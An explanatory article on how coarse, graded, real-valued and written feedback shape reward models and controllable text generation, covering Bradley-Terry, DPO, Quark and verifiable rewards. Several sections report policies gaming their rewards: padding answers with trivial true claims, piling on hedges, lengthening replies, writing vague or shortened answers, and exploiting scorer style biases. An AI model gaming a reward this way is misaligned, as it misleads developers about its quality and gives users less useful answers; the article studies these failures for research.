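# Coarse reward labels, real-valued scores and written feedback in controllable text generation

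## From human judgement to controllable text

Controllable text generation lets a user or developer choose qualities of the generated text, such as tone, length or accuracy. Most generators are now large language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by sampling from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. A model trained only on internet text learns to continue text of every quality, including insults and errors. Developers therefore ask people to judge the model's outputs and train it further on those judgements. The best-known method for doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

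Most of the judgements are coarse. A rater marks one answer as better than another, gives a thumbs up or down, or picks one of a few levels. Researchers disagree about whether such labels leave out information that training needs, and whether finer numbers or written comments would supply it.

### One question, four answers

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk, and a model produces four answers.

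- A: "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water."
- B: "Six minutes in boiling water."
- C: "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water. Eggs are also a great source of protein!"
- D: "Ten minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water."

A rater who can cook likes A best. C is nearly as good but has padding. B leaves out the cold water, so the yolk goes on cooking. D is wrong, though it differs from A by a single word. Here is what might end up on file under four kinds of feedback, with invented numbers:

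| Feedback | Record |
|---|---|
| Binary choice | A over B; A over C; A over D |
| Graded choice | A slightly better than B; A slightly better than C; A much better than D |
| Number from 0 to 1 | A 0.92; C 0.85; B 0.75; D 0.10 |
| Sentence | On D: "Ten minutes gives a firm yolk. The rest is fine." |

The binary preference labels in the first row all record only that A won, so they don't distinguish a wrong cooking time from a superfluous remark about protein. A graded preference label (also called ordinal feedback) does distinguish them, but it doesn't measure how far apart "slightly" and "much" are. Real-valued feedback, or cardinal feedback, does measure the difference, and here the gap between A and D is about twelve times the gap between A and C. The numbers still don't show that B contains too little and C too much. Written feedback can state this, though a comment seldom specifies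 how much a fault matters.

A coarse label can also work quite well. If the rater gave each answer a thumbs up or down, A, B and C would probably get a thumbs up and D a thumbs down. Those labels would identify the one serious error and lose only the small differences between A, B and C. How much a coarse label loses therefore depends on where its boundary falls as well as on how many levels it has.

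According to the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023), simpler feedback formats are easier to collect and train on but contain less information. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, add that comparisons and rankings don't record how strong a preference is or why someone holds it.

### From a label to a reward

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used human judgements to train a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Their raters read a prompt and four outputs and picked the best one. Each record held the prompt, the four texts and the number of the winner. For the egg question, it would show that A won but not how B, C and D ranked, which a full ranking would preserve. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out that ranking $N$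 outputs yields $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking four answers yields six pairs, while rating them yields four data points. Because the six pairs all follow from one ordering, they provide less information than six separate judgements.

People cannot score every output that a model produces during training. Developers therefore train a reward model, which predicts the reward for any output, a number measuring how good that output is by some standard. Ziegler and colleagues built theirs from the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

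Fitting such a model to choices requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two outputs, and $r$ is the hidden reward behind the rater's choices. Equal rewards give each output a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the better output a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training then looks for the parameters $\phi$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

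$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. If the reward model scores both alike, the loss on that pair is 0.69. Putting the winner two points ahead lowers it to 0.13, and putting it two points behind raises it to 2.13. The four-way choice of Ziegler and colleagues works in the same way, with the winner's $e^{r}$ divided by the sum over all four outputs.

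The formula assumes that one fixed reward function lies behind every human choice in the data. Chaudhari and colleagues note that this averages over the raters and can produce rewards that match no single person's preferences. Raters do differ. In four-way comparisons of sentiment and of summaries, the researchers on the 2019 study agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing.

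The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference in reward, so the size of that difference can be estimated from how often each text wins. If A beats C in 73 of 100 comparisons, the difference is about 1. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise two objections. Real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency. Even a known frequency can mislead, because nearly everyone prefers a text without a spelling mistake to the same text with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Bradley-Terry assigns both improvements the same difference in reward, even though the second matters far more.

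For a single pair, the reward model's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so no finite gap is best. In practice the other pairs limit the gap, because the same network has to score thousands of similar answers. A reward model can therefore pick up information about how strong a preference is without any rater having stated it, but only through the way the network generalises from one pair to another.

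Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves every preference probability unchanged. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore also leave open whether the best answer about eggs deserves a higher score than the best answer about tax.

### Maximising the reward

A label reaches the generator in one of two ways: as a quantity to maximise, or as a condition placed before the prompt. RLHF takes the first way. It adjusts the policy $\pi$, the text-generating model in training, towards

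$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The subtracted term is the KL penalty. It grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Ziegler and colleagues used it to keep the outputs varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. In their style tasks it also helped define the goal, because the raters judged style and the penalty had to preserve coherence and topic. When they weakened the penalty in a test with an artificial sentiment reward, the policy earned more reward but wrote less natural text. In the style tasks themselves, 5,000 human choices were enough to train a model that people preferred to the untuned one 86% of the time.

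Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the problem above,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

in which $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference of two rewards. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

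$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, most strongly on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. The formula still includes the KL constraint, through the reference model. The original 2023 experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters.

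DPO removes a stage of the pipeline but keeps the Bradley-Terry model and the same binary labels. The size of a reward gap matters because, under $\pi^*$, the odds of writing A instead of D are the original model's odds multiplied by $\exp\big((r_A - r_D)/\beta\big)$. If the learned reward for D is too high, the policy will write D too often, even if it ranks the two answers correctly.

### Conditioning on the reward

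Maximisation produces a policy with one fixed tendency. The other way leaves a control in the user's hands. Conditional training teaches the model to produce each output given a label $c$ of its quality, by maximising an ordinary likelihood, which Jiang and colleagues write in general form as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta\big(y^{j} \mid x^{j}, c^{j}\big)$$

Answer D stays in the training data with a label that marks it as poor. The model learns which text goes with which label, but the training objective does not favour good text over bad. The preference for good text enters only when the model is used, when the developer or user supplies the label for good text and the model samples from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c^{+})$.

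One origin of the method is control codes. *CTRL* (2019) introduced a 1.6-billion-parameter language model whose text always began with a code, so that it learned $p(x\mid c)$ instead of $p(x)$. Most of its roughly 50 codes named a topic or a kind of source, but the code for reviews, followed by a high or low rating, could serve as a sentiment label. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used it this way to generate positive and negative text from CTRL.

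The other root is reinforcement learning, where several researchers proposed in 2019 to use the reward as an input instead of a target. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, treated rewards as commands that define the task, and Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to follow commands of the form "obtain so much total reward in so much time". Supervised learning normally needs examples of the best action, which a learner starting from scratch does not have. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) avoids this problem by treating an action that led to a mediocre result as a perfect example of how to get a mediocre result. A model trained on many such examples can then be asked for a high result, though it may not succeed, since the best results may be rare or absent in its data. By 2023, according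 to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the idea had had most success with transformers (the architecture behind language models) trained on fixed sets of past behaviour.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) combines both lines of work. It sorts a model's outputs by reward into a few equal-sized groups and gives each group its own reward token, a special symbol placed with the prompt. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, moved conditioning into pretraining. They used an automatic scorer $R$ to give every sentence or line of the training text a number. They put one token before each segment that scored at least a threshold $t$ and another before the rest, in effect "good" and "bad", and then trained on tokens and text together. To generate text, they started from the "good" token. With a small 124-million-parameter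 model, the average toxicity score of the output (a classifier's estimated probability that a text is toxic) fell from 0.0141 under standard training to 0.0011.

### Where the fine detail disappears

Korbak's two tokens and a rater's binary choice each have two values, but they lose information at different points, so the remedies differ.

Discretisation at collection happens when the rater gives a judgement. A rater comparing A with D may know that D is far worse, but if the form allows only the answer "A", no later processing can recover that opinion from the record. Some forms allow graded answers. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that datasets increasingly record answers such as "slightly better" or "significantly better", while RLHF and DPO both rest on a model made for binary comparisons. A graded label is still discretised, but with more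 levels. To avoid discretisation altogether, a developer has to ask for a number on a continuous scale, and can then fit the reward model by least squares, minimising $\sum (r_\phi(x,y) - s)^2$ over the recorded scores $s$.

Discretisation at use happens later, when a developer sorts an existing real-valued reward into levels. Korbak and colleagues reduced each segment's score to one of two tokens, and Lu and colleagues reduced each output's score to a rank group. This step is reversible, since the developer can move the threshold, add levels or use the full score without going back to the raters. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which contains Korbak and colleagues' pretraining study, notes that changing the threshold alters the balance between good behaviour and general ability.

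Many systems could lose information twice, first when raters give only binary preferences and again when a developer sorts the reward model's scores into five levels. The scores are real-valued, but the model infers them from wins and losses. Whitfill and Slocum criticize earlier algorithms that allow for strength of preference because those algorithms took that strength from a reward model trained on binary choices. Sorting scores across prompts has another weakness, since the comparisons don't establish how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. An experiment that compares two levels with five, or five with the raw score, therefore measures the information lost when the scores are used, not what raters could have added at the start.

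There are three views on what to do. Defenders of coarse labels say that people give them more reliably than fine scores and that little useful information is lost. Ziegler and colleagues concluded this in 2019, after raters struggled to give consistent numbers and comparisons proved almost as useful on synthetic tasks. Advocates of finer numbers reply that training must weigh an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another, and *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) argues that preferences alone can leave a model far from the best available, even with unlimited, noise-free data. Advocates of written feedback say that even a precise score leaves out what *Bridging the Gap* calls detailed information about problems with the output, such as D needing "six" instead of "ten".

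## The case for a few reward levels

A yes-or-no judgement takes little time, and two judges will often agree on it. It is also hard to misread, whereas one rater's 0.7 may be another's 0.85. Defenders of coarse labels also argue that every automatic scorer makes mistakes, and that a policy trained to maximise the score will exploit them. Suppose a reward model gives "Boil it for six minutes" 0.91 and "Six minutes in boiling water" 0.88. The answers are equally good, so the gap is an error, perhaps a bias towards imperatives. A policy trained on the raw scores will learn to write imperatives. If the developer first converts scores above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0, both answers get 1, an answer with the wrong time gets 0, and only the cooking time affects the reward.

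The argument for using a few reward levels rests on the assumption that large differences in a score mostly reflect quality and small ones mostly reflect the scorer's errors. When that is true, grouping scores into levels removes more error than information.

### How Quark works

Lu and colleagues designed Quark to rid a language model of an unwanted habit, such as writing insults. It starts from a pretrained model $p_0$, a set of prompts and a scorer, and trains a copy $p_\theta$ in a loop:

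1. The model writes a continuation for each prompt.
2. The scorer gives each continuation a reward, and the text joins a growing pool.
3. The algorithm sorts the whole pool by reward and cuts it into $K$ equal groups, or quantiles. Each group $\mathcal{D}^k$ has its own reward token $r_k$.
4. The model trains on texts from all the groups, each with its group's token placed before the prompt.
5. The model writes new continuations after the top token $r_K$, and the loop returns to step 2.

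After training, the developer puts $r_K$ before every prompt. The objective in step 4 is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}^k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)-\beta\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x,r_k)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual likelihood of conditional training. The second is an exact KL penalty, which compares the trained model's probabilities with the original model's for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models at the time, estimated the penalty from the sampled tokens alone. The penalty is large when the trained model gives almost no probability to a token that the original model favours, so it discourages a loss of variety.

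PPO also trains a second network to predict the average reward, and subtracts that prediction from the reward to keep the updates steady. Quark instead sorts texts into groups by score. It treats a text with an extremely high score like any other text in the top group, so the score cannot cause an extreme update.

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on GPT-2 large with $K=5$, using 85,000 prompts for training and 10,000 non-toxic prompts for testing. They used scores from Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, as the reward. The model generated 25 continuations for each test prompt, and the main measure was the toxicity of the most toxic one, averaged over prompts. The untuned model scored 0.527, PPO 0.218 and Quark 0.196. Quark's text was also more fluent than PPO's, with a perplexity of 12.47 against 14.27. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model,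 so lower is better.

The same API supplied both the reward and the test score, so part of the improvement could come from learning the API's quirks. Human judges saw less difference. On these prompts, they called Quark's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons and PPO's in another 12%. On a second set of prompts, from creative writing, they favoured Quark by 15% to 8%. The two algorithms also differ in several ways besides the reward levels, so Quark's lead is only indirect evidence for coarse rewards.

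Quark did worse on repetition. With eight levels, it reached a diversity score of 0.35, compared with 0.61 for an existing method that directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens. Combining the two gave 0.67. When a fault such as repetition can be measured token by token, the model has less need to learn about it from a label on the whole text.

### What the ablations found

Lu and colleagues then varied the parts of Quark one at a time. As they raised the number of quantiles from 3 to 9, toxicity fell and language quality worsened slightly.

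Simple arithmetic explains the fall. The top group covers the percentiles from $1-1/K$ to 1, so its mean percentile is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)+1\Big]=1-\frac{1}{2K}$$

With three groups, the top token labels texts that are at the 83rd percentile on average. With five groups the average is the 90th percentile, and with nine it is the 94th. The gains shrink as $K$ grows, and the top group falls from a third of the pool to a ninth, which leaves the model fewer texts from which to learn what the top token means. A developer could in principle get the same top group as with nine levels by using two and placing the cut at the 89th percentile instead of the middle, so the ablation doesn't show that the extra distinctions among lower-scoring texts helped.

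Training on the best quantile alone cut toxicity from 0.194 to 0.115 on the validation prompts. But the ratio of distinct two-word sequences to text length fell from 0.79 to 0.43, and perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the few texts in that quantile. The poorer texts seem to keep the model's language varied, and their separate reward tokens keep the model from associating their faults with the top token.

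Much of Quark's effect came from step 5, which generates new texts using the top token. Toxicity stayed at 0.291 when the original model generated them instead, and was about as bad, at 0.286, when the tokens were chosen at random. The KL penalty affected fluency more than toxicity, which hardly changed. Perplexity was 13.29 with no penalty, 13.86 with an estimated penalty and 12.72 with the exact one.

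Each round of sorting also changes what the tokens mean, because a quantile is relative to the current pool. As the model improves, the pool gains more good texts, and a text that was in the top group may end up in the middle. Lu and colleagues found that toxicity fell in every quantile as training went on. This drift is harmless if the developer only uses the top token, but it would matter to a user who wanted the middle token to keep a fixed meaning, such as "moderately formal".

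### Quantising the scores and adding noise

Quark turns levels into tokens, but levels can also help a policy that maximises a reward. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) used them this way in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, again with GPT-2 large. Each token's reward is the change in a classifier's output when the token is added to the text. If "dreadful" lowers the estimated probability of positive sentiment from 0.7 to 0.2, that word gets a low reward and its neighbours don't.

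They worried that a policy trained on these rewards would come to imitate the classifier's scoring pattern, so they first divided the rewards into quantiles and then moved each reward by a random amount within its own interval. This can change the order of rewards within an interval but preserves the order between intervals. For example, in an interval from 0.6 to 0.7, rewards of 0.61 and 0.69 may change places, but neither can drop below a reward from the interval beneath.

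When Li and colleagues trained on the raw classifier scores instead, the policy controlled sentiment less accurately and its text was less diverse. This version dropped both the quantising and the noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the levels. In a further test that comes closer to isolating it, the results depended heavily on the amount of noise when there were no quantiles, but were stable with quantiles.

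The number of quantiles had little effect on the final result, which seems to conflict with Quark. The results probably differ because the levels have different functions. In Quark, $K$ determines how good the texts labelled with the top token are. Here, training always pushes the policy toward higher reward, and the number of quantiles only determines how much of the ordering the noise can change.

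Li and colleagues also reran the older methods on toxicity with a different scorer, and Quark again beat PPO, with a score of 0.237 against 0.288. Li and colleagues still expect policies to find shortcuts when the scorer is too simple.

### Why correctness checks give 0 or 1

Since 2024, the most prominent use of binary rewards has been in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer, or runs a set of tests on code.

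These checks give 0 or 1 because the property they test usually has two values. If the answer is 42, 41 is wrong, and its closeness is weak evidence about the reasoning behind it. A finer score would have to grade the steps, and Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that doing this reliably is still an open problem. A program that compares answers also takes little compute and gives the policy little to exploit. According to *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), such rewards have worked well because they are reliable and the policy cannot directly manipulate them.

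Su and colleagues' experiments include a simple attempt at partial credit. Their binary rule checked whether the reference answer appeared in the model's answer. Their graded rule measured word overlap, the number of words the two answers share divided by the number of words in either. On school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 43.4% of the questions correctly before training. Training with the binary rule raised this to 57.2%, while training with the graded rule lowered it to 41.7%. Word overlap gives finer scores than a yes or no, but it measures shared wording rather than correctness.

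Their study also supports the claim that binary verdicts are consistent, at least between models. Two language models judged whether answers matched an expert's reference, and their Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was above 0.86 on mathematics and above 0.88 on college subjects.

A rule could verify the answers to only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the questions across subjects. For the rest, Su and colleagues favour a graded reward, equal to the probability that a judging model assigns to the answer being correct. They report that it outperforms rule-based binary rewards on free-form answers, though that comparison changes the judge as well as the scale. *Soft-SVeRL* makes a related point about requests with several requirements, where an answer may meet only some.

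### Binary and continuous rewards for factual accuracy

Recent comparisons mostly use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that makes small differences in reward matter a great deal. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose two of four answers score 0.91 and the other two 0.92. The mean is 0.915 and the standard deviation 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 give the same advantages. A meaningless difference of 0.01 therefore changes the policy as much as the difference between a wrong answer and a right one. If a coarse reward gives all four answers the same value, all have zero advantage and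 the policy doesn't change.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, in the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Their binary reward is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the whole answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. The rewards they compared it with included VeriScore, the share of an answer's claims that the pages support, and a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10.

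| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Quality rating, 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore, continuous | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Using VeriScore as the reward reduced false claims in long answers almost as much as the binary reward did, but it made general answers much less helpful on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges helpfulness. The policy trained with VeriScore had learned to add true but irrelevant facts and to make statements so general that they could hardly be false. With the binary reward, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

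*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, describes a similar exploit. If the penalty is the share of claims that are false, a model can reduce it by padding the answer with true but trivial claims. Adding ten such claims to an answer with 2 false claims out of 10 lowers the error rate from 20% to 10% without correcting anything. A reward that requires an error-free answer is 0 in both cases.

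The binary reward differed from VeriScore in scale, but it also judged the answer as a whole and checked for contradictions instead of support. Two further tests by Chen and colleagues help to separate these factors. When they kept their checking model but asked it for a rating from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the model's bias towards certain styles. This result favours the binary scale. When they made VeriScore binary with a threshold of 0.5, helpfulness still suffered. An answer could earn full reward with nearly half its claims unsupported, so using two levels did not help when the threshold was in the wrong place.

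A policy can also exploit an all-or-nothing reward by writing shorter answers, which are less likely to contain an error. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 60% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. With a weak KL penalty, the policy did produce brief, uninformative answers, and a penalty three times as strong prevented this.

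### When a reward model sees differences that aren't there

Many qualities, such as tact or clarity, have no reference answer, so developers have to rely on a reward model. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that such models are oversensitive, because they give different scores to equally good answers. When the prompt asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one popular reward model scored Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8. A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer famous names.

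A scorer's discriminative ability is the chance that it gives the better of two answers the higher score, and its specificity is the chance that it gives two equally good answers the same score. In the simplest model, quality comes in whole steps and the scorer adds a random error of up to half a step in either direction. If a developer treats score gaps smaller than $\varepsilon$ steps as ties, discriminative ability is $1-\varepsilon^2/2$ for answers one step apart, and specificity is $\varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)$. A larger $\varepsilon$ improves specificity but reduces discriminative ability, and the average of the two never exceeds 5/6. But if quality has only two levels, splitting the scores at the midpoint between them makes both properties equal to 1.

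The proof assumes that quality comes in steps. If quality varied continuously, no two answers would be exactly equal and specificity would measure nothing. Viswanathan and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people can perceive only limited differences between answers.

In practice nobody knows where the steps are, so their algorithm estimates them. It runs the reward model four times on each answer, with a random 2% of its units switched off, to see how much the score varies. It then groups answers whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other and replaces the scores with the groups' ranks. On a benchmark of questions with several right answers, this raised the specificity of the Wimbledon example's reward model from 42.4% to 52.5% and lowered its discriminative ability only from 99.2% to 97.4%. Cutting the scores at the median reduced discriminative ability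 to 67.6%, because a median cut puts half the answers on each side even when only one of them is wrong. Quark's equal-sized groups have the same weakness, since they would separate texts even if all were equally harmless.

The researchers deliberately built a flawed reward model to test whether reward levels prevent exploitation. Four-fifths of its training pairs rewarded following the instructions, and one-fifth rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores improved at first, then filled its answers with hedges and followed instructions less well. A policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept its accuracy.

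They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four existing reward models at two strengths of KL penalty, and tested it on three benchmarks. Grouped scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and there was no significant difference in the other 14. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold with three training runs per setting. In one of the 14, average accuracy in mathematics fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a single run broke down, but the runs varied too widely for the fall to count as significant. The experiments used one base model and one training algorithm, and the researchers warn that coarser rewards may slow learning.

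Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *Echo-N1*, when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to give empathetic replies. When they used a reward model's raw score as the reward, the policy soon learned to write ever longer replies, whatever their content. Using the estimated probability that a reply beat a fixed reference reply postponed this from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing the probability with a plain win or loss also delayed the exploit. Zhang and colleagues present this as a gain in robustness, though delaying the exploit doesn't fix the flaw in the reward model.

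### When every answer gets the same label

When every answer in a group gets the same label, the advantage is zero, which protects a policy from false differences but can also stop it from learning. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time and writes eight answers per group, all eight fail in 92% of groups. At a 50% success rate, all eight get the same label in fewer than 1% of groups. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) argues that a binary reward on hard problems gives no signal most of the time and an outsized one on the rare success. A policy can then settle on a confident wrong answer, because nothing in the reward favours any other. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends continuous rewards for this reason, preferably ones that measure the goal itself and so are hard to exploit. It accepts binary rewards for tasks that are truly pass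 or fail, if the model already succeeds sometimes.

With only two reward levels, designers must also decide how to score answers that are neither right nor wrong. In the binary scheme that *TruthRL* (2025) tested, "I don't know" and a false answer both earn −1. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance, and the trained model almost stopped abstaining. Chen and colleagues instead gave "I don't know" a 1. Abstaining then never earns less than answering, so only the KL penalty keeps the model answering. Their model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

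One possible fix is to add a third level, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected reward of $2p-1$, so guessing is better than abstaining only when $p$ is above one half. In *TruthRL*, this kept a useful amount of abstention. *KARL* (2026) found that the same three values could make a model abstain on everything, perhaps because the paper's questions were so hard that guessing had a negative expected reward. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", all the advantages are zero again and learning stops.

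## What is lost when a reward is cut into levels

Cutting a reward into a few levels can preserve most of its variation and still lose information that training needs. It takes little information to sort outputs into good and bad, but more to decide how much likelier one answer should be than another, or whether a better answer on one prompt is worth a worse answer on another.

### How many bits a label can hold

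A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A label with $K$ levels carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 1 bit for two levels, 2.32 for five and 2.81 for seven. Going from two levels to five more than doubles the limit, while going from five to seven adds only about half a bit.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons. Picking the best of four answers yields at most 2 bits. Ranking all four settles six pairwise comparisons, which could yield 6 bits if they were independent, but the ranking yields at most 4.58 bits because there are only 24 possible orders.

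Labels often carry less information than their number of levels allows. If raters give 90% of outputs a thumbs up, each label carries at most 0.47 bits on average. Developers also discard information they have paid for. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the raters for Meta's Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Since either output could win, each comparison had eight possible outcomes and could carry up to 3 bits. Meta's developers then merged the two highest strengths and dropped all comparisons with lower strengths, so each comparison they kept carried at most 1 bit.

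A real number has no such limit on paper, but rater error imposes one. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, a score carries

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of error}}\right)\ \text{bits}$$

When quality and rater error have equal variance, a real-valued score carries half a bit of information about quality. When the standard deviation of quality is three times that of the error, the score carries 1.66 bits, which is still below the maximum for five levels. A continuous scale therefore has a large advantage only if raters can use it precisely.

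Richer answers also take longer to give. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in a task where a program learns which words have a positive sentiment. They timed people, then ran the learning with simulated annotators based on human ratings.

| Question to the annotator | Possible answers | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
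| Label one word | 2 | 4.4 | 1,310 |
| Pick the most extreme of four words and label it | 8 | 6.5 | 468 |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 120 | 17.3 | 191 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives about 95 minutes for single labels, 51 for picking and 55 for ranking. Ranking needs the fewest answers but takes slightly more annotator time than picking.

### Differences inside a level

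Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a developer cuts the range into $K$ equal bins and replaces each reward with the middle of its bin. The original rewards have a variance of $1/12$. The replacement removes the variance within each bin, which is $1/(12K^2)$ because the bin has width $1/K$. The share lost is therefore $1/K^2$, which is 25% for two levels, 11% for three and 4% for five.

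Rewards that cluster in the middle lose more. If they follow a normal distribution and the developer splits them at the median, the means of the two halves lie $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, standard deviations either side of the centre. Replacing each reward with the mean of its half loses $1 - 2/\pi$, or 36%, of the variance. Five equally large groups lose only about 10%, but about 85% of that loss falls in the top and bottom groups, which include the most extreme rewards. The top group matters most in a method like Quark.

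A few levels thus preserve most of the variance in the rewards if the boundaries suit the data. The four egg answers had rewards of 0.92, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.10. Cutting between 0.75 and 0.10 loses 3% of the variance, while cutting at the median loses 50% because it groups the wrong answer with one that is only incomplete.

These percentages are averages over all outputs. When two answers fall in the same level, the difference between their rewards is lost entirely. With five bins, rewards of 0.81 and 0.99 get the same label, while 0.79 and 0.81 get different labels and appear to be 0.2 apart.

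Training can increase the information lost when a reward is cut into levels. Once all of a policy's answers score above 0.8, they all get the top label, and the share of the reward variance lost rises from 4% to 100%. Quark avoids this by sorting its pool into levels again in every round.

### What one comparison reveals about a gap

A binary comparison has no fixed boundary on the quality scale. It loses information because it records only which answer the rater thought was ahead. One way to derive the Bradley-Terry model makes this explicit. The rater perceives the true reward gap $d$ plus a random error,

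$$z = d + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ follows the standard logistic distribution, and chooses the first answer if $z$ is positive. The chance of that is exactly $\sigma(d)$. Real-valued feedback would record $z$ itself, while a binary preference label records only its sign.

Fisher information measures how precisely an observation determines an unknown number. If each of $n$ independent observations carries information $I$, the best estimate has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{nI}$. Observing $z$ gives $I = 1/3$ for any gap. Observing only the choice gives

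$$I(d)=\sigma(d)\big(1-\sigma(d)\big),$$

which is largest when the answers are equally good and shrinks quickly as the gap grows.

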